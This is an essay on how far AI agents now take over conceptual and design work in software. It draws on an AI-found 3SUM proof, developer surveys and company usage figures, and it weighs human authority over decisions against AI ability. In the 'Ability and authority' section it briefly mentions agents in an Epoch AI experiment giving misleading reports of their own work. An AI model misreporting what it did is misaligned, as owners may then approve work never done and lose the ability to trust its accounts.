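Some of the strongest evidence that AI can do hard conceptual work comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best known methods took roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which proves that an exponent of 1.9992 is possible. Vassilevska Williams writes in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and that she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

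For a billion numbers, *n*² divided by *n*^1.9992 is about 1.017, so the new method would cut running time by less than 2% even if each step took no longer than before. But Brooks counted algorithms among the essential difficulties of software, and a model found one that specialists had missed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that conceptual work naturally belongs to people.

It fits Brooker's argument well, because a proof is either valid or not, however strange its method. No such check exists for the structure of an order system. The problem was also already stated precisely. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that even when people give a model only a generic prompt, their expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model or verifying the answer. In one of its examples, a member of Anthropic's staff who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take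 a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. A person still chose the problem, and mathematicians had long agreed that it was worth solving.

### What developers kept in late 2025 and what has changed

Developers who used agents in 2025 mostly kept design for themselves. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers at work between August and October of that year and surveyed another 99. Eleven of the 13 had design work to do, and all 11 controlled it. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised an agent's draft, and one wrote a plan and had an agent polish it. Two said control was important for meeting stakeholders' requirements, and two wanted to protect confidential information.

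In the survey, 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned directing the architecture, although they weren't asked about it. Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI-related projects on GitHub, so they probably liked using AI.

Anthropic (2025) found much the same among 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They kept for themselves high-level thinking and decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation, and they reported the smallest productivity gains in design and planning. But many called the boundary a "moving target". Within six months, design and planning had grown from 1% to 10% of employees' Claude Code use. These percentages don't show how much of the company's design work Claude did.

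The boundary seems to have moved since then. In Ververs and colleagues' 2026 survey, most agent users still decided for themselves what a task must achieve, but nearly half would share or hand over the work of developing ideas for a plan. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction, while Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model, working from a fairly vague prompt.

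Both companies sell the models they praise. Counting decisions can also mislead, because some matter much more than others. If an agent makes 95 choices about how to run experiments and a person makes five about which question to study, the person may still determine most of the result. Even so, the engineers at Anthropic who expected to revise the division of work between people and AI seem to have been right.

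### Ability and authority

People might keep making decisions even if AI became better at making them. A patient can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends, because it is the patient's body. Similarly, the person who owns a software project's goals may keep the right to decide.

This reason is convincing when the right decision depends only on what somebody wants. The shop can be generous about late cancellations and earn less, or be strict and annoy some customers. An agent could predict how each policy would affect sales, but it cannot discover a preference the owner has not yet formed. Somebody also has to answer for the result. If the refund rule is illegal, the shop is liable whether or not an agent suggested it. The misleading reports in Epoch AI's experiment are a further reason to keep control, since an owner who relies on an agent's account of its own work may approve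 work that was never done. Better models could remove this last reason, but not the other two.

The case against people keeping design is that owners already delegate most decisions they are responsible for. A shop owner is responsible for the building's wiring but lets an electrician design it. If agents became as dependable as good electricians, owners could let them design software too, perhaps with insurance against mistakes. Competition would encourage this, because a company that reviews every decision will be slower than one that doesn't.

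Keeping the authority to decide also does not guarantee that people use it. Half of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed had approved plans they did not fully understand. A person who always approves makes no real decisions but still takes the blame. Authority cannot make up for lost skill, because people need skill to notice a bad plan.

One of Anthropic's engineers compared trusting Claude to trusting Google Maps, which the engineer first used only on unfamiliar routes and now follows even on the daily commute. Drivers who do this still choose the destination but no longer choose the route. In software, much of specification is like choosing the destination, and most of design is like choosing the route. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) points out that a program's structure reflects reasons that are often hidden from an agent, such as old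 constraints nobody wrote down. That is a good reason for people to stay involved in design today, but the agent's difficulty here is missing information, and a team could supply more of it.

Some design decisions affect the owner's goals, such as which personal data to store or whether to depend on one supplier for ten years. Owners will probably want to keep making those decisions themselves. Few owners care whether a program uses optional fields or named states, as long as later changes stay easy and safe. If agents learn to make such technical choices well, authority over decisions will protect the job of the manager who decides what customers are owed much better than that of the developer who decides how to organise the code.
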